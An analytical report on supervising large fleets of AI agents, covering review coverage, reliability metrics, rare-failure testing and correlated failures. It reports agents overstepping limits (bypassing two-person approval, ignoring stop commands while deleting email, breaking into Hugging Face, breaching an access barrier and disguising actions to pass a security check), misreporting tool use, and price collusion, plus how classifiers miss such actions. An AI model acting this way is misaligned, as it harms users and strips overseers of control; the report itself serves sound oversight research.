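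Approval before an action is the only kind of review that can prevent all of the harm. It is also the slowest, because the agent has to wait. At 20 actions per run, the example fleet takes 10 million actions a day, and approving each in five seconds would take more than 1,700 people. Approving a plan instead of each action saves most of this work, but the agent may not follow the plan. An approval step can also fail without anyone noticing. At Amazon, an agent that inherited an engineer's access rights bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

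Many experienced users prefer to watch and step in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's data, experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many harmful actions users stop.

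A person watching an agent also needs a reliable way to stop it. A director at Meta saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

Reviewing a run afterwards doesn't delay the agent, and the reviewer can see the whole result. But reviewers can only undo harm that is reversible. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that three quarters of the unsafe actions in its audit of agents' runs were irreversible. If that share held for the example fleet, reviewers who read every run and caught 90% of the harmful actions could undo at most 11 of the 50 that occur each day. They could also find recurring faults and get someone to fix them. But reviewers need a record of what the agents did, and only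 20% of the developers studied in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Fewer agents, or fewer decisions

Davenport proposes banning large swarms of agents because human attention is limited. His best-known example is a test in which 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately. They found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Google DeepMind researchers, whom Davenport cites, also think such groups must be easy to monitor if they are to be governed, but they expect agents to monitor one another, while Davenport wants people to do it.

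Limiting groups to about ten agents, the number he thinks people can follow, would raise coverage, but ten is still too many for agents like those in the example. Together they would do 500 runs a day, leaving their supervisor less than a minute to review each run. A person who reviews 100 runs a day can cover only two of these agents. Ten might be reasonable if each agent spent a whole day on one task and the supervisor could follow such long runs.

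A ban on swarms also wouldn't limit the total number of agents. A thousand companies with ten agents each would do as many runs as the example fleet and should expect the same 50 harmful actions a day before review. With a supervisor for every ten agents and full coverage, five would get through at a catch rate of 0.9, and 43 at the catch rate from Anthropic's test. Davenport's case is stronger where the danger comes from agents acting together, as in the break-in, because smaller groups would limit that danger even if their supervisors missed most individual mistakes.

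The main alternative is to keep human review only for high-risk actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting certain others. Similarly, Anthropic made automated checking the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The formula shows why this is attractive. When a company sorts runs by risk, coverage of all runs matters less than *s*, the share of harmful runs that the sorting sends to a reviewer. The rate of failures that get through becomes

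*r* × (1 − *sd*)

Suppose 1% of the example fleet's runs contain 99% of its harmful actions, and the company can tell in advance which runs these are. The same 50 reviewers can read all of those runs. With a catch rate of 0.9, they stop about 45 harmful actions a day instead of 0.45. Each reviewer also sees about one harmful run a day instead of one every 100 days, which should help them stay alert.

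Human review of risky actions works only if there are few enough to read. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible. In the example fleet, that would be 80,000 actions a day, leaving 50 reviewers 18 seconds for each. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of single actions, and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering. Agents that mostly send emails or buy things would take many more irreversible actions.

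The company also has to recognise the risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automated classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. If a similar classifier selected the actions for people to review in the example fleet, about 13 harmful actions a day would get through if the reviewers' catch rate were 0.9, and about 44 if it matched the rate from the test with planted commands.

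Some risks are invisible when the task begins. The agent that deleted the production database was doing routine work on a test system. It used an access token issued for managing web domains, but the token unexpectedly also allowed it to delete production data. A company that sorted tasks by their descriptions would have rated this one low-risk.

Asking people less often doesn't guarantee that they will think harder about each request. In Yan's second group, 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Overall, they blocked fewer overreaching actions. The stakes were low and imaginary, so people might be more careful with a hospital's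 database, but a company shouldn't assume that they will be.

Planting known errors in agents' work can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing this and giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss too many. If one run in 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer who reads 100 runs a day sees about one a day. The method takes up some of the reviewers' time and amounts to workplace surveillance. It also measures the catch rate only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

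## How reliable agents are, and how rare a failure can be measured

Reviewers stop only a small share of a large fleet's harmful actions, so the fleet's safety depends mainly on how rarely its agents take them. The owner needs to know this rate before the agents start work. A hundred test runs will almost certainly reveal a failure that happens once in ten runs. But the example fleet needs a rate of one in 182.5 million for its agents to take only one harmful action a year, and a test of ordinary size can't distinguish that rate from one in a million.

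### Accuracy and reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made tools fail at random.

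They divided reliability into four dimensions, which they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with 12 metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same result, steps and cost | Successes in five attempts at one task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools, new data formats and reworded requests | Accuracy under the new conditions, divided by normal accuracy |
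| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Share of runs with a violation, times average severity |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had already solved in another attempt. They coped well with broken tools but less well with reworded requests. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. A company needs those predictions if it wants to send such tasks to a person.

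The finding on consistency depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define it. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds 10% or 90% of the time scores 0.64. This is deliberate, because the metric is meant to be independent of accuracy, but it means an agent can become far more useful without its consistency score rising.

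The safety results matter most for unattended agents, and they are more encouraging. The newest models broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that did something catastrophic in 1% of its runs would still get a safety score of 0.99.

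The tests are far too small to measure the failure rates that matter in a large fleet. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each agent five times on each task, for a total of 130 runs per agent. An agent with the example fleet's failure rate would have about a 99% chance of completing all 130 without a harmful action. Faulty tasks also become a bigger problem as agents improve, because if the answer key is wrong for 1% of tasks, a perfect agent scores only 99%.

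According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, an online summary of the study, an agent that acts alone and fails unpredictably in 10% of its tasks is unacceptable. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six newer models in November 2026 on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Time horizons

An agent's success rate also depends on how long the task is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, then gives the tasks to agents and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate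 is 80%. Agents usually work several times faster than people.

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

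The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. Both figures are uncertain. METR soon corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) then gave Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

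The speed of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

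### From 50% to 99.9%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success declines with length. It assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that every minute of human working time in a task carries the same risk of a failure that ruins the whole task. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

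The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The same formula describes a chain of steps that all have to succeed, with minutes in place of steps. Using it for agents implies that they are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

The longest task that an agent can complete with probability *p* is

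*T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. Each additional nine of reliability then cuts the horizon to a tenth of its previous length.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

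*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, agents therefore do better on very long tasks than Ord's first model predicts, but worse on short ones.

The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or about one work week.

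| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

For an agent that completes a week's work half the time, the longest tasks it can do with 99% reliability may thus take a person anywhere from a few minutes to half an hour. Even this range understates the uncertainty. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than his, but his curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish them because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

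In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A small change in an agent's success rate could therefore move its 99% horizon from one end of this range to the other.

The hazard rate can fall even if an agent doesn't get more careful as it works. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, even if the rate were constant within each task. METR's data include such a mixture. On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can recognise the tasks its agent always fails can give them to people, as with the foreign invoices.

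If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the agent in the table would need about 22 months to do week-long tasks with 99% reliability under the constant-hazard model, and another year for each further nine. With *k* at 0.6, it would need about three years to reach 99% and another 20 months for each further nine. Both estimates are extrapolated from uncertain curves, but they suggest that agents become highly reliable at a task years after they first succeed at it.

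Time horizons measure how often agents finish tasks, not how often they do harm, so METR's data can't confirm that the risk of a harmful action is also constant per minute of work. If it is, an agent that takes a harmful action in one of every 10,000 half-hour tasks would do so in about one of every 125 week-long (40-hour) tasks.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an agent does *n* test runs without a harmful action. Its failure rate *r* could still be above zero, because an agent that rarely fails will often pass a short test. The chance of passing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

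*r* = 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If an agent completed the 130 τ-bench runs with no violations, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3%, which would mean about 11,500 harmful runs a day in the example fleet. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because five attempts at one task are weaker evidence than attempts at five different tasks.

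To show that the example fleet takes no more than one harmful action a year, its owner would need about 547 million runs without a harmful action, which is three years of work for the whole fleet. If one harmful action occurs during the test, the upper bound rises to 4.7/*n*, so the test has to last 4.7 years. To be 95% sure of a year with no harmful action, the owner needs a rate about 20 times lower, and showing that would take about 60 years of running the fleet without a failure.

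An agent that only just meets the requirement will probably fail such a test. If it takes one harmful action a year on average, its chance of getting through three years without any is 5%. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to take harmful actions about 28 times less often than the requirement allows.

The model also has to stay the same throughout the test. OpenAI released four of the models it studied in its own tests, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in about seven months. At that pace, more than a dozen newer models would appear during a three-year test, and each would need its own test. Results from an old version are still relevant to a new one, but nobody can say exactly how relevant.

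Engineers faced the problem of measuring rare failures long before there were AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates that aviation demands. The limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software meets it takes about three billion hours of testing without such a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years.

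Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. With no other evidence, if the example fleet completed a year without failure, it would have about an even chance of completing another. Evidence about how engineers designed and built the program can raise this figure, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that all the available evidence together could not validate the strictest requirements for complex software.

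In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the United States. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Car makers can be fairly sure of noticing a death, but testers may miss some of an agent's harmful actions. If they notice only a share *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*nd*). With the simple text search that missed 77% of unsafe actions in an earlier audit of agents' runs, the example agent fleet's test would take 13 years instead of three.

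### Forecasting failures before release

Developers can learn more from each test run by making it resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method that starts with real ChatGPT conversations between users and the current model. The developers cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count how many show each known kind. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is in use, the same graders examine real conversations so that OpenAI can check the forecast.

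Models often recognise ordinary tests and may behave better in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled about 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests. It labelled only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, so it could hardly tell the simulation from real use.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about its use of tools. They revised these forecasts after the model's release but before seeing how it had behaved.

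The method correctly predicted whether the rate of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in seven (54%). But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the new method was right in 20 and the old one in 16.

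Predicting the actual rate was harder. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in eight. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, so assuming no change worked well. But that assumption is a poor substitute for a forecast because it can never predict a new danger.

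The worst forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Even the previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and say they have since fixed what they think was the main one. If an error of this size is still possible, a company with a fixed limit on its failure rate should release a new version only if the forecast rate is at most 1/21 of that limit.

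ChatGPT conversations are also easier to simulate than the work of agents. A test agent can't have access to live systems, because it might do the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 records of coding agents working inside OpenAI. At first, a model that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model a copy of the code and examples of real tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

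Researchers outside the company don't have such records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The results were useful for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents.

The rule of three also applies to simulation. With 100,000 conversations, a misbehaviour has to occur about three times per 100,000 for testers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI says it can't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If each run of the example fleet counts as one message, a harmful action slightly rarer than that could still happen more than twice a day, or about 900 times a year. The threshold for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour was higher,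 at about one in 35,000, because Williams and colleagues assumed their audit might miss anything with fewer than ten examples in the sample.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test can provide information about rare failures even if none occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model will respond to each test prompt with a particular harmful behaviour. This probability can be so small that the behaviour is unlikely to appear in a few attempts. If the behaviour consists of writing a specific text, they can calculate its probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next.

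Jones and colleagues then look only at the prompts with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For these prompts, the extremes follow roughly a straight line on the scale −ln(−ln *p*), so the researchers can extend the line to much larger numbers of prompts.

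Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing harm, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4. If it moves a third of the remaining way with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of ten million prompts should cause harm about once in 15 attempts. A developer who tried each of the 10,000 prompts once would probably see no harm.

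The forecasts held up for up to 1,000 times more prompts than the researchers had tested. At that ratio, about 180,000 test runs would be enough to forecast a year of the example fleet's work. But an agent's run is much harder to analyse than a single reply, because an agent can delete a database in many different ways and the outcome also depends on how its tools respond. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test. If users give their agents a new kind of task, or someone tries to trick them, the worst cases may be far from the forecast.

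Williams and colleagues suggest another way to find rare failures, by testing risky situations more often than they occur and then correcting for this in the calculation. If 1% of the example fleet's runs carried all of the risk, testing only those runs would cut the three-year test to about 11 days. But the test would miss any danger in the other 99% if that assumption were wrong.

### Failures that the tests missed

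In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a new model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then paused access because the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

The cases it describes came from the same persistence that made the model useful. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, the model was supposed to share its results only inside the company, but it also found conflicting instructions to publish them. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the barrier limiting its outside access, then posted the results publicly. In another, it disguised part of what it was doing to get past an automated security check. Many safeguards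 checked one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence of actions if each step looked acceptable.

More runs of the old tests might not have revealed these failures. OpenAI had designed the tests for models that worked for shorter periods, and a model that gives up after a few minutes won't spend an hour looking for a way out. The rule of three applies only to the situations that a test covers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulations that start from an older model's conversations have the same limitation.

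OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines the whole course of the model's work and can pause it. When OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to shut down every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. These results are good evidence that the safeguards work against failures OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

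OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. If that period was six weeks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one serious case every two weeks. With ten times as many copies of the model and the same failure rate per copy, the bound would be five cases a week.

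## Why failures come in groups

Agents can fail in groups because they share something that goes wrong, such as a faulty update, or because one agent's failure causes others. This clustering doesn't change the average number of failures, but it greatly increases the number on the worst days.

### What correlation changes

In just under five hours, each agent in the example fleet does ten runs, so it has about a one in 1,000 chance of taking a harmful action. With 10,000 agents, an average of ten do harm in each five-hour period. The variation around that average depends on the correlation, *ρ*, between the failures of any two agents, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they only ever fail together.

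The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If an agent fails in a given period with probability *r*, its own variance is *r*(1 − *r*). Each of the *N* agents adds this amount to the variance of the total, and its correlation with each of the *N* − 1 others adds a further *ρr*(1 − *r*). The variance of the number of failing agents is therefore

*Nr*(1 − *r*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

The standard deviation is the square root of this, and is roughly the typical distance from the average.

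| Correlation | Chance that a second agent fails if the first does | Average number of failing agents | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 316 |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two agents would be hard to notice, because when one fails, the other still almost always works. But the fleet contains nearly 50 million pairs of agents, and across all of them the correlation raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32.

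For example, the correlation would be 0.01 if about seven agents did harm in each of 99 periods out of 100 and about 324 did in the other, which would happen about once every 20 days. If failures were independent, a company whose staff could repair 64 harmful actions a day would keep up nearly every day. In this example, it would need about ten days to clear the backlog after each bad period.

In the extreme case, a single trigger makes all 10,000 agents fail at once. The fleet does no harm for an average of 200 days, and then every agent does damage within the same five hours. The average is still ten failures per five-hour period. An owner who watched this fleet for its first 90 days would have a 64% chance of seeing no failures.

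Correlation also makes a large fleet's failure rate less predictable. When failures are independent, the rate becomes more predictable as the fleet grows, which is why insurers like to have many customers. With a correlation of 0.01, the failure rate of 10,000 agents is only as predictable as that of 99 independent ones, and increasing the fleet to a million agents raises that equivalent only to 100. The rule of three also assumes independent runs, so 10,000 copies all passing a safety test on the same afternoon is much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent passes.

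### Causes that agents share

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts of a system fail together because of something they share. Agents in one fleet usually share a model, so if one misunderstands a situation, the others probably will too. The misunderstanding can go unnoticed until many agents meet that situation at once, such as when a new tax form comes into use on 1 January.

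An update can put a new fault into every agent within minutes, unless the company releases it in stages. Shared instructions can do the same without any change to the model. If a company tells its agents to close inactive accounts, they may all decide that a customer who hasn't logged in for a month is inactive. A faulty tool can make agents do harm even when they reason well. If a currency converter returns prices that are a hundred times too low, every shopping agent that relies on it will overpay.

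Hostile input differs from the other causes because someone chooses it. An attacker can test a misleading web page on a private copy of the agent until it works, then put the page where thousands of agents will read it. The fleet's past failure rate does little to predict this risk, because the attacker looks for the rare situations in which the agents fail.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds shared surroundings as a cause of group failures. An example is a code repository that every agent in an AI company uses. If something in the repository leads one agent to misbehave, it may lead all the others to misbehave too. The agents could do this without a secret long-term goal or an agreed signal, so evidence that a model has no such goal doesn't rule out a sudden failure of the whole group.

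### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, which limits the protection a company gets from using several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

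Two models gave the same wrong answer more often if they had the same developer or basic design. Pairs of more accurate models also did so, even when their developers and designs differed. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a company may find it harder to avoid the remaining ones by switching between suppliers.

Newer work also finds that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so a majority vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come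 from other research, so part of the gap may be due to the questions, since a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Kim, Garg and their co-authors also simulated a job market to see how shared judgements affect people. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of them were presumably a poor match for the job, so not every shared rejection was an error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranked low couldn't count on another employer's model to correct the mistake.

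None of these studies measured the correlation between harmful actions. An agreement rate gives the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the chance that both are wrong. The errors they measured were also common, while harmful actions are rare. But a correlation far below 0.77 can cause serious problems in a large fleet, since 0.01 is enough to make the standard deviation ten times larger.

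### What copies of one model do

Most fleets don't even have the protection of different models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which 30 Claude agents started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They could have chosen almost any name, so this is stronger evidence of similarity than agreement on a question with four possible answers.

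Other groups behaved similarly. Agents free to write any short story repeatedly called it "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned one another.

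Duplicate names do little damage, but the same similarity between agents can lead them to exhaust a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking repeatedly is reasonable for a single agent, and a test with only one agent would probably have found no problem.

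Similar agents can also harm outsiders by cooperating with one another. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost every agent the same amount, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

These agents had nearly identical instructions and histories, unlike many real agents. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. Anthropic didn't test this prediction, but it is plausible because context is one of the few things that distinguish two copies of a model. Anthropic still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

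Suppose variety divides the example fleet into ten groups of 1,000, so that a trigger that affects every agent in one group doesn't affect the others. The worst case is now 1,000 agents failing at once instead of 10,000. But if each agent is as likely to fail as before, such an event happens every 20 days on average instead of every 200. The total harm is the same, but a company is much more likely to survive ten smaller failures than one large one. This works only if the groups have different weaknesses. Different customers and tasks won't help if every agent depends on the same faulty payment service.

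### Failures that spread

Agents can also fail together when nothing went wrong for all of them at the start. An agent may write a false statement in a shared document, for example, and mislead every agent that relies on it later. Let *R* be the average number of other agents that each failing agent causes to fail. The first failure causes *R* more, these cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average size of the whole outbreak is

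1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

An outbreak averages two agents if *R* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and 20 if it is 0.95. In the example fleet, an *R* of 0.9 would turn 50 harmful actions a day into about 500. Outbreaks would vary widely in size. With that *R*, if each failing agent affects others at random and independently, about 40% of outbreaks would end with the first agent and about one in 60 would reach more than 100 agents.

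If *R* is above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the last, so an outbreak can spread to most of the population, though it may still die out early by chance. In the simplest epidemic model, an outbreak with an *R* of 2 has a 20% chance of dying out early. Otherwise, it reaches about 80% of the population, or 8,000 agents in the example fleet.

The number of agents doesn't determine *R* by itself. If an agent has contact with *k* others and passes its failure to each with probability *p*, then

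*R* = *pk*

so outbreaks can grow when *k* is greater than 1/*p*. Suppose *p* is 10%. In a fleet of 10,000 agents that each hand work to three others, *R* is 0.3 and the average outbreak is 1.4 agents. In a team of 50 that all read one another's messages, *R* is 4.9, and a single error will probably reach nearly everyone. The large fleet can keep growing without raising *R* if each agent still has only three contacts. If all its agents use one message channel, however, every new agent gives all the others another contact.

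Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a model of this kind and tested it by planting one false statement in groups of agents working together over several rounds. Agents in their model can also recover. If an agent drops the false statement with probability *g* in each round, it keeps the statement for an average of 1/*g* rounds, so *R* is roughly *pk*/*g* when each agent has *k* contacts.

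The agents hardly recovered. In groups where everyone could exchange messages, the best fit was a *p* of 37% and a *g* of 2.5% per round, so an agent typically kept the false statement for 40 rounds. Across four arrangements, including chains, the statement eventually reached 82% to 100% of agents, with the full 100% in groups built around a central agent. Xie and colleagues then added a system that traces where each claim came from and intervenes when an error spreads. It kept the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

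Checking also matters in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. The study used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, such as financial analysis and fixing software, and gave every arrangement the same computing budget.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
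|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Several agents that don't communicate | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents that all exchange messages | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Agents under a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Agents under a coordinator who also exchange messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination errors caused, based on the records the agents left. It doesn't mean that 17 times as many tasks failed. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as with one agent, and the average completion rates in the table suggest an even smaller difference for most arrangements. After the researchers accounted for other features of the arrangements, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

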